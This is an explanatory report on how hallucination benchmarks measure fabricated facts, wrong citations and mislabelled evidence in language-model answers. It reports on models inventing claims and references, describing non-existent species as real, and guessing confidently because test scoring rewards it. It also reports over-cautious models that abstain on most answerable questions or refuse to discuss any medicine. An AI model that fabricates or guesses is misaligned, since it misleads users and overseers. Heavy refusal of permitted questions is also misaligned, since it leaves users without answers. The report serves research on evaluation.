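# Measuring fabricated facts, wrong citations and mislabelled evidence in language-model answers with fixed test sets

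## What the three errors are

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to answer questions, summarise documents and write research reports with references. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are right. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models produce citations, attributes this to training. Predicting the next word favours plausible text over accurate text, and later training on human feedback can make the problem worse by rewarding a confident reply over "I don't know".

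An answer can state something that the evidence does not support. It can also state something true but cite a source that does not support it, or cite the right source but misdescribe it, for instance by calling a survey an experiment. People often call all three errors "hallucination". To count them separately, a tester needs exact definitions, a set of questions with known answers, and a way to grade what the models write.

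### The terms

A claim is one statement in an answer that a grader can check by itself. "The drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes" contains two claims. How to divide an answer is not always so obvious, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, treat it as a design decision for whoever builds the test. They also warn against dropping hedges when dividing an answer, because "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, uses the same unit in its "measurement probes", automated checks that isolate each claim in an answer and compare it with the cited source.

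A citation is a reference that an answer attaches to a claim. The terminology in this area is loose. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text with traceable evidence and found that 75% spoke of citing, 62% of attributing and 13% of quoting, with some using more than one term. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, define a citation more exactly, as a pair made up of the sentence that carries the reference and the passage in the cited work that should justify it. If the passage does not support the sentence, the citation is incorrect. They treat references to works that do not exist as a separate problem, which a checker can often catch by looking the work up. Both count as citation errors. A non-existent reference cites a work that was never published, while a misattributed citation attaches a correct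 claim to a real work that does not support it.

A provenance label is whatever an answer says about the kind of evidence behind a claim, such as that it comes from a randomised trial or a first-hand report, or that the model inferred it. Some recent systems make models produce these labels in a fixed format. *GenProve* (2026) tags the link between an answer sentence and its source as "quotation" if the sentence copies or closely paraphrases the source, "compression" if it condenses the source, and "inference" if it draws a conclusion from it. *VisProve* (2026) uses the same tags for scientific documents with figures and tables, and reserves "inference" for content that the source does not state and that requires a comparison, a calculation or a deduction. An answer mislabels its provenance if it calls a survey a trial or presents the model's own calculation as a figure from the source.

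A fixed test set is a collection of questions that stays the same for every model tested. Each entry, or item, holds a question, its source documents, a reference answer and the grading rules. The grader is often a judge, a second language model that marks errors in the answers. Judges make mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check a judge's marks against human ones on a representative sample.

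### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented: the drug, the documents and the answer.

Document A is a randomised trial. The researchers used chance to decide which patients got the drug, and the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit). Document B is an observational study. Its researchers gave nobody anything. They followed people who already took the drug and people who did not, and the users had fewer strokes and fewer hospital stays. A model receives both documents, and a user asks what the drug does. It answers:

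> In a randomised trial, the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 mmHg (Document A). People who took it had fewer strokes (Document A). In a randomised trial, people who took it had fewer hospital stays (Document B). The drug halved the rate of kidney failure (Document B).

A grader checks whether each claim is correct, meaning that the reference evidence (A and B together) supports it. The grader also checks whether the cited work alone supports the claim, and whether the answer correctly describes the kind of evidence.

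| Claim | Correct? | Cited work supports it? | Evidence described correctly? | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fell by 8 mmHg | Yes | Yes | Yes | No error | None |
| Fewer strokes | Yes | No: B does, A does not | No label given | Misattributed citation | Cite B |
| Fewer hospital stays | Yes | Yes | No: B is observational | Mislabelled provenance | Change the label to "observational study" |
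| Kidney failure halved | No | No | No label given | Fabricated claim | Remove the claim |

The hospital claim is the easiest to grade wrongly. The sentence "in a randomised trial, people who took it had fewer hospital stays" is false, because no trial found that, and a hurried grader would mark it as fabricated. The grader has to judge the claim without the label "randomised trial", and Document B supports that claim. The wrong label still matters, because it gives the reader much more reason to credit the drug. People who take a drug may be younger or richer than people who do not, or see a doctor more often, and any of these differences could explain the fewer hospital stays. Assigning the drug by chance evens out such differences, at least on average.

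For medical papers, a grader can often answer the third question by checking a database. PubMed, the main index of the biomedical literature, tags its records by publication type, with separate tags for randomised controlled trials and observational studies. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) sorted papers by these tags using a priority rule, under which a record tagged as both a randomised trial and a journal article counted as a trial.

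The kidney claim is harder to classify, because a third study might show that the drug does halve kidney failure. Here, a claim is "fabricated" if the answer states it as fact but the test's reference evidence does not support it. The term does not imply intent, and a fabricated claim may still be true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose a more lenient scheme, in which a claim can be true, false or unknown relative to a stated body of reference facts, and an unknown claim should not automatically count as a hallucination. The stricter rule suits a test in which the model has to answer from the documents it received, since a user who checks A and B will find nothing about kidneys in either. It suits a test of general knowledge only if the reference evidence is thorough, because otherwise the grader will penalize models for true claims that the evidence omits.

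The kidney claim also fails the second question. It still counts once, as fabricated, since the term "misattributed citation" applies only to correct claims.

These errors also occur separately in real answers. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) prints a reply from GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, that makes a valid correction about precipitation but falsely attributes it to Science Magazine and the World Health Organization. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a correct claim can come with a made-up citation. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) also separates the first and third questions, giving medical claims one label for truth and another for the grade of the evidence. Its main finding is that the strength of the evidence can be recovered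 from a model's internal activity but not from the grade the model states. If that holds up, some labels are wrong because the model fails to report information it has, not because the information is missing.

### Why the repairs differ

In the example, deleting the stroke claim would remove a true and useful finding whose only fault was its reference. Finding a new citation for the kidney claim would be worse, because nothing in A or B supports the claim and a new reference would make it look better supported. Neither repair would fix the hospital claim, which only needs the words "randomised trial" removed.

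Tests of correction tools support this. *AtomCite* (2026) compares two other tools, CiteFix and RARR, with its own system, which checks which page of a long document a citation points to. CiteFix was good at redirecting wrong citations to the right page but could not remove fabricated claims. RARR, which edits the text itself, rarely acted on citations to the wrong page, and its edits damaged some correct claims. Redirecting citations and removing claims failed independently, so a correction system needs to be able to do both.

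Misdiagnosis can also make answers worse. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a verifier flags claims that the European guidelines do not support and a rewriter then changes them. In 15 of 160 audited cases, the verifier rejected a correct claim and the rewriter turned it into an error. In another 11, the claim was medically defensible but absent from the guidelines, and the system weakened it until it passed the verifier. Those 11 are real instances of the kidney problem, because whether they count as errors depends on whether the guidelines are supposed to be the only evidence.

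There can be more than one way to remedy a fabricated claim, even when it has been correctly diagnosed. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens* that training a model to abstain (decline to answer when unsure) prevents some false statements but does not add to the model's knowledge. Giving it documents to consult does add knowledge, though someone may still have to check the result.

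### Why one "hallucination rate" is ambiguous

The example answer has four claims and four citations, and a company could truthfully report any of four different figures as its hallucination rate. One of the four claims is fabricated (25%), two of the four citations point to a document that does not support the claim (50%), and three of the four claims contain some kind of error (75%). If whole answers are counted instead, the rate is 100%, because the only answer contains a fabricated claim.

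Published rates differ in this way. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall (current version October 2026), divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is correct answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions. It therefore gets about 12 questions in a hundred wrong, out of about 21 that it does not answer correctly, which gives a hallucination rate of around 57%. That rate sounds alarming, yet the model has the best net score on the test. The three lowest rates include 8% for LFM3-1.7B, but that figure alone doesn't show how many questions the model got right, because a model can also keep its rate down by declining to answer.

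Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard that defines the hallucination rate differently. Models summarise articles, a detection model scores each summary for consistency with its article, and the rate is the share of summaries that score below a threshold. The rate excludes refusals, and a summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as a summary with ten. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which tests models on life-cycle assessment, the accounting of a product's environmental effects, uses a third definition that covers only citations. Oddly, the formula as printed has correct citations in the numerator, so a model whose citations were all correct would have a hallucination rate of 1.

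Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when a user asks where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who tests summaries would mark an error because the reply contradicts the passage, but someone who tests general knowledge would not. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the user's input. By that definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. A test with Paris as its reference answer would count the same reply as a fabricated claim.

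Researchers seem to be aware of this confusion. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error, rather than, for example, an admission of uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that papers should distinguish confident errors from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own paper had done so. Readers can interpret an error rate once they know which error it counts and its denominator, the total by which the number of errors is divided.

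### Why the test set stays fixed

If two models answer different questions, a gap between their error rates may come from the questions. When Vectara replaced the 1,000 articles in its leaderboard with more than 7,700, many of them longer and harder, and retested models from the old leaderboard, their error rates were much higher. Vectara had also changed the prompt slightly, but it expected the rise and attributes it to the new articles. Artificial Analysis likewise warns that most models score lower on version 1.1 of its test because it removed questions that had become too easy, not because the models got worse. Keeping the test items, grading rules and judge the same rules out these explanations.

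Fixed test items can go out of date, and they can leak into the text that later models train on. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five popular factual tests and found a considerable portion of their items out of date, so a model with current knowledge is marked wrong for correct answers. The drug example is fairly unlikely to go out of date, because its evidence is supplied with the question and Document B will always report fewer strokes. A question about the latest Olympics, however, goes out of date every four years. Either question can leak if the tester publishes it.

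One way to avoid leaked answers is to generate new questions for every run, as Bang and colleagues do. They concede that this makes results harder to reproduce, because the new sets have to be similar enough that scores barely change between them. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of tests for programming models, instead recommends fixed sets for comparing methods under a stable protocol, and changing sets for judging the newest models where leaked answers are the main worry.

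## Fabricated facts

Researchers have identified fabricated claims by comparing them with three standards: real-world facts, the documents supplied with the question, and the model's training text. Some answers pass one standard and fail another, so a tester has to choose a standard before writing any test items.

### Three standards

The oldest way to judge whether a model has fabricated something is to compare its output with the document it was given. Researchers who studied automatic summaries and translations used "hallucination" for output that was unfaithful to its source text. That definition fits chatbots poorly, because people often ask them questions without attaching a source. Some researchers extended the word to any statement that contradicts established facts, and others objected. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts the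 dispute, including a 2024 argument by Augenstein and colleagues that hallucination and factual error are different concepts. Under that distinction, a grader can find a hallucination using only the evidence the model was supposed to use, but needs an outside authority on what is true to find a factual error.

Bang and colleagues build HalluLens on this distinction. They call an output an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the user's input, and an extrinsic one if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it. They don't count a controversial statement as a hallucination if something in the training data supports it.

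*Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala that uses a stricter version of the training-data standard. The framework defines truth only by the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. This definition works well in proofs but is harder to apply in a test, because outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues get round this by assuming that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia.

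The standards conflict when a model faithfully copies a false statement. In one of Bang and colleagues' examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. Bang and colleagues mark "Mars" right and "Paris" wrong, whereas a grader who checked answers against the world would do the reverse. Models often fail this kind of item. On FaithEval, an existing test included in HalluLens, they often answer from common knowledge even though the passages contradict it.

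Under the training-data standard, falsehoods that a model copies from its training data also don't count as hallucinations. TruthfulQA, an older test of popular misconceptions, marks a model wrong for repeating a myth that people often write down. Bang and colleagues class that as a factual error rather than a hallucination, because the model reproduced text it was trained on.

A lucky guess causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model never saw the birthday of a little-known chemist, guesses 12 March and happens to be right. The claim is correct when checked against the world, but it is fabricated if the model was supposed to answer from documents that omit the birthday. It is also fabricated when judged against the training data, though a grader can't tell that from the answer alone. Asking again sometimes exposes a guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues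 (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025, without web search and with an instruction to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Defining a fabricated claim by the test's reference evidence lets each task use a suitable standard. For a summary, the evidence is the document, so an error copied from the document is not a fabrication. For a question answered from memory, the evidence is an independently checked answer, so a lucky guess passes. Lucky guesses are less likely when a question has many possible answers. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, while a guess at a true-or-false question is right half the time.

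### Short closed-book questions

A closed-book question requires the model to answer from memory, with no documents or web search. Bang and colleagues produce 5,000 of them for PreciseWikiQA, the first of their three new tests, as follows:

1. Sort good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central each page is among Wikipedia's links, a rough proxy for how often its content appears in training data. Draw 500 pages from each group.
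2. Pick one section of each page at random and have a model write a question that the section fully answers.
3. In a separate step, have a model answer the question from the section. This becomes the reference answer. Discard the question if the section does not answer it or if the answer is longer than ten words.
4. Put the question to the tested model without the section.
5. Have a judge decide whether the model abstained and, if it did not, whether its answer matches the reference answer.

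For a fixed set, a tester would run steps 1 to 3 once and keep the questions. The reference answers also need checking. In a sample, only 97.2% were correct, so even a model that answered every question correctly would appear to make a few errors.

The results, published in April 2025, are for models that are now old, but they show why one number is not enough to compare models. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) abstained on 4% of the questions and got 45% of its attempts wrong. Llama-3.1-405B abstained on 57% and got 27% of its attempts wrong. GPT-4o answered more of the questions correctly, 53% against 32%. A user might prefer GPT-4o if they can easily check its answers, and Llama otherwise.

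### Questions about things that do not exist

A tester can also ask about something that does not exist, in which case any specific detail in the answer is a fabrication. The tester needs no reference answer, but has to confirm that the thing does not exist.

Bang and colleagues make up names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they mix words from real names to make new ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and check each against a database of real names. This gives 8,000 questions. For businesses, events and products, they use two language models to generate names and a third to combine them, then run a web search to rule out real ones. They use three models because a model often recognises names it generated itself. A judge then decides whether each response treats the named thing as real. The false acceptance rate is the share of responses that do.

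GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the invented businesses, events and products as real. Llama-3.1-405B accepted 11% and 2%, and the small Mistral-7B accepted 95% and 78%. GPT-4o described imaginary species even though it gave the most correct answers on PreciseWikiQA.

A low false acceptance rate can also come from excessive caution. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of the non-existent things on average, the second-lowest figure among 13 models, but it also abstained on 83% of the PreciseWikiQA questions, all of which have answers. The Gemma models refused to discuss any medicines, real or not, which improved their scores on this test. The test therefore also needs questions about real things, ideally from the same subjects and in the same wording.

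Hedged replies are hard to grade. One Claude model described the non-existent "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was all it could confidently provide. The claims that the plant exists and that it is native to Mexico are both fabricated, but the reply sounds careful, so a grader who judges its overall tone could miss them.

### Long answers, checked claim by claim

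People also ask models for whole paragraphs, and a single verdict on a biography with thirty claims doesn't show how many of them are wrong. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a biography into small factual statements and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks statements against web search results and adds a measure of how much the answer covers. The models tested in both papers are long out of date, but later tests still check answers statement by statement.

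LongWiki, the long-answer test in HalluLens, has 250 prompts, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A language model splits each answer that isn't a refusal into claims. The system then collects Wikipedia pages related to the prompt, cuts them into short passages and keeps the five most similar to each claim. A model decides whether those passages support the claim.

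LongWiki reports three scores. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Recall at 32 is the number of supported claims divided by 32, so very short answers score low. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low. In an invented example, an answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 75%, a recall of 47% and an F1 of 58%. An answer with only four claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 12.5% and an F1 of 22%.

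Precision alone, as in FActScore, would favour the four-claim answer. F1 corrects this but can hide differences in error rate. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet both scored about 58.5 on F1 in LongWiki, yet the evidence did not support 35% of Haiku's claims and 43% of Sonnet's. Sonnet matched Haiku's score by making more claims. To measure fabrication, a tester should report precision and the number of claims separately. The target of 32 claims is also somewhat arbitrary, since a narrow question may not need that many.

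Splitting an answer into claims can leave some out. Bang and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the Japanese Empress's flag has a similar chrysanthemum design, but smaller, on a white background and in a square shape. Their extracted claims cover the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape but not the size, so the test would miss an error in the size. Retrieval can cause the opposite mistake, because a true claim looks fabricated if the five retrieved passages don't contain evidence for it.

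Bang and colleagues avoid using web search as evidence because they want to test consistency with training data, and they consider search better suited to testing factual accuracy. Live search results also change, so the same answer to a question in a fixed test set could pass one month and fail the next.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-book test that checks answers against real-world facts. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded those that were too easy, ambiguous or dependent on one source's wording. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers,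 so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

The tested models get no documents or search, and the prompt tells them that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

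Three scores follow from those counts. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The Omniscience Index is the original name for the net score, correct answers minus wrong ones. The third is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

The hallucination rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which is often smaller. The table gives both for four models at launch in November 2025. The hallucination rates for the two Claude models come from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The last column is calculated from rounded figures.

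| Model, without search | Correct (of all questions) | Hallucination rate (of answers not correct) | Wrong (of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | about 31% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and only two of the other 35 models scored above zero. GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Opus but guessed far more often. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

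Scores have since risen considerably. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page lists a top index of 44 in 2026, for GPT-6 Astra (high), on the same 6,000 questions. Most of the gain seems to come from knowledge, since the best accuracy rose from 39% to 67% and the leading models still guess often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Claude Fable 5 (67.2%, up from 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6%, up from 63.6%), while the index stayed level.

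Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine points higher than Fable 5's, but by calculation its wrong answers rose only from about 22 to about 24 per hundred questions. Part of the rise in the rate comes from the denominator, which shrinks as a model answers more questions correctly. If Fable 5.1 had given as many wrong answers as Fable 5, its rate would still have risen to about 67%.

The rates also depend on the run. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives Fable 5's hallucination rate as 55%, not 63.6%. Fable 5's scores also include another model's answers. Artificial Analysis disclosed that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in place of Fable 5 in the June 2026 run.

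Artificial Analysis reports that the lowest hallucination rate on the current 3,000-question version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (high). These two models rarely guess, but they must answer fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score, 67. They must either have less knowledge or abstain more. A model with a 4% hallucination rate that answered 70% of the questions correctly would have a net score of about 69 and lead the table.

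### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation for why models guess so much, covering how errors arise and why later training fails to remove them.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern, so nobody could work them out from other facts. Birthdays are the standard example. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a statement with the simpler job of classifying a statement as valid or invalid. They show that any language model can double as such a classifier, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Suppose that half the statements to classify are true and half are random errors. Then:

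error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid ÷ erroneous responses) − miscalibration

The third term is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and it is usually small after this stage of training. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it misclassifies nearly half of them, and nearly all the birthdays it produces are wrong. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

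This doesn't make fabrication inevitable. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The second stage of the argument explains why developers don't end up with something closer to that:

1. Most influential tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention.
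2. A model that is unsure still has some chance of guessing correctly.
3. A guess therefore has a positive expected score, while an abstention scores zero. Guessing always pays, however unsure the model is.
4. Developers train and select models to do well on these tests.
5. Training therefore favours guessing over admitting uncertainty.

For the first premise, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still rank below a reply containing fabrications. The third premise is simple arithmetic. The fourth is the least secure because it concerns what companies do, which the paper does not measure.

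Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and tell the model the price. A test sets a confidence threshold t, gives one point for a correct answer and zero for an abstention, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model should give it at t = 0.5, where the expected score is 0.2, and abstain at t = 0.75, where answering would lose 0.6 points on average.

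The Omniscience Index deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct half a point, which would lower this threshold to one third. Their prompt discourages wrong answers but doesn't state the penalty, whereas Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. Without it, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does might each suit a different penalty, and their ranking would partly reflect which one happened to match the penalty the tester chose.

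### Objections and replies

The argument shows that tests reward guessing, but not how much of the fabrication in real answers results from that reward. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) separates two failures: a model may be unable to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, or its threshold for answering may be too low. Only the second is a matter of incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but don't separate their effects empirically. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats "rewards favor answering" as a hypothesis. It calls for an experiment that randomly assigns different reward rules in training, then measures fabrication, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same items.

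In the launch results for AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus were within three points of each other on accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 48%. Missing knowledge alone can hardly explain that gap, which seems to reflect how readily the models guess. This gives some indirect support to the idea that test scores encourage guessing, although the figures can't show that the scores caused the difference.

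Models also abstain more than one might expect from the argument. In PreciseWikiQA, models abstained on 1% to 83% of questions, even though the usual tests give almost no credit for abstaining. Other parts of training must therefore encourage abstention. This is a problem for the claim that models will always learn to guess, but not for the weaker claim that current tests encourage guessing, which is all the proposed remedy needs.

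Web search reduces a model's need to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't remove the incentive. When a search finds no clear answer, guessing still scores better than abstaining.

A fixed penalty is also crude, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date, and a model can hedge or leave out a doubtful detail instead of abstaining completely. Kalai and colleagues concede both points but argue that even an arbitrary threshold allows fair grading if the model is given it in advance. Their formal analysis is harder to apply to long answers because it counts a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date is as bad as one with twenty. A claim-by-claim count would be more informative.

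Kalai and colleagues want penalties for wrong answers in the tests that developers already compete on. They think that adding separate hallucination tests would achieve little, because a model that always guesses would still beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know on all the other tests. Artificial Analysis has gone some way towards such penalties in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%.

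However, this combination can penalise a model for knowing more. A model with roughly Fable 5.2's results gives 79 correct answers in a hundred, 12 wrong ones, and 9 abstentions or partial answers. If it learns the answer to one question it used to abstain on, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%. On the index's 100-point scale, it gains 0.10 points for accuracy and loses 0.14 for hallucination. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose avoids this, because a correct answer always adds a point and never changes the points deducted for wrong ones.

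## References to works that do not exist

A reference gives a work's title, authors, year and venue (the journal or conference that published it), and often an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. A model can get any of these details wrong. A reference counts as non-existent only if nobody ever published the work it describes. If the work exists but the reference gives the wrong author, year or identifier, the reference contains a metadata error. A tester should count metadata errors separately, because a reader can usually still find a work from a reference with the wrong year.

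### Where the line falls

In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), Denny, Barbre and colleagues checked reference lists in computing education papers. They found one reference that gave the correct title, venue and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. They classed the reference as hallucinated because the author names were verifiably false. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test for citation checkers, similarly counts a reference as hallucinated if its author list doesn't match the published record. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used a narrower definition. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), another test for citation checkers, the conference's instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a remotely similar title, and they explicitly exclude swapped author lists.

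The ICML rule is better for counting non-existent references, because the paper on code generation exists and both its title and its DOI lead to it. The stricter rules are more useful for spotting references that a language model probably wrote, since a careless human rarely replaces a whole author list. The choice of rule also changes the ranking of checkers on *HALLMARK*, because four of its 14 types of faulty reference describe real works.

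Estimates of how many faulty references are entirely invented vary widely. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 faulty references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. He classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and invented details. Four attached a real identifier to the wrong details, two contained unfilled templates such as "Firstname Lastname", and one was mainly a plausible invented title. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) classed only 6.0% of models' faulty references as outright fabrications, 58.3% as "probable real" and 31% as near misses. Much of the difference is probably due to how the samples were selected. Staff at GPTZero, a detection company, had already checked Ansari's 100 by hand to rule out real but poorly indexed sources, whereas the other study started from references that a checker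 had failed to match. A tester who reports every unmatched reference as non-existent is likely to overstate how many are invented.

### How to check a reference

Most large studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Extract the title, authors, year, venue and identifier from the reference.
2. Search several indexes for the title, because no single index covers everything. Common choices are Crossref, which registers DOIs, PubMed for medicine, and the broader OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar.
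3. Score how closely the cited title matches each title that the search returns, and accept matches above a threshold.
4. Compare the authors, year and venue with the index record, and check that the identifier leads to the same work. Differences at this step are usually metadata errors.
5. Send unresolved references to a person, who can look through the publisher's site or the conference proceedings.

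Some checkers combine steps 3 and 4 in one score. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, rate the match on each detail from 0 to 1 and weight the ratings:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

They label a reference as existing if it scores at least 0.85, fabricated if it scores below 0.60, and unresolved in between. The code-generation reference would score 0.80 because everything except the authors matches, so it would be unresolved and a person would check it.

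Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real. They could not resolve the other 15, so a careful report needs a category for unresolved references.

### Why checkers raise false alarms

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a reference if its title is more than 0.9 similar to an indexed title, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Only 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or less, so the threshold seems to reject few real references, but most of the references the checker flagged were false alarms. It flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references from 56,381 published papers, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them. Of these, 1,301 were real academic works and 490 were websites, blogs or other non-academic sources. Of the remaining 739,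 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong metadata.

The main reason is that non-existent references are rare in published papers. In an invented example, a checker catches every non-existent reference and wrongly flags 0.4% of real ones. If 10 out of 10,000 references are non-existent, it raises 10 correct alarms and 40 false ones. If 5,000 are non-existent, it raises 5,000 correct alarms and 20 false ones. Xu and colleagues saw the same contrast. When they ran their checker on references that language models had generated, about half of which were invalid, 392 of 400 sampled alarms were correct.

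Errors in the indexes add to the problem. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229, the printed paper was right and the publisher's data was garbled, often by a special character such as the ñ in "Chesñevar". In a separate search for hallucinated references, they confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates. Of these, 13 were entirely invented and 17 had real titles, so the ICML rule would count only about 13.

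Lowering the threshold would reduce false alarms but would also accept invented titles that resemble real ones. Automated tools face the same trade-off. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five and found them useful for early warnings but limited by extraction errors, incomplete databases and inconsistent results.

A checker's detection rate doesn't show how often it wrongly flags genuine references. The checker in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) flagged 796 of 807 fabricated references from submissions that a conference had rejected, and *Hallucination Detector* (2026) flagged 94 of the 100 NeurIPS references. Neither set contained any genuine references, so a checker that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

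### Three hard cases

Researchers often post a preprint, an early version of a paper, and change its title before formal publication. A reference to the old title may then match nothing in an index that lists only the new one. If the preprint appeared under the cited title, the reference is correct, though perhaps out of date.

Xu and colleagues describe a similar case. A 2021 paper cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", and searches in Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science index, found nothing. A person eventually found a paper by the same authors at the same venue under a much longer title, so the reference had a metadata error. The weighted score above handles such cases badly. A reference with the right authors, a year that is off by one and a different venue scores 0.275 before the title is counted. The checker would then accept it only if the titles were at least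 about 96% similar, and would label it fabricated if they were less than about 54% similar. A better test is to search by author and year, then look at the preprint's earlier versions.

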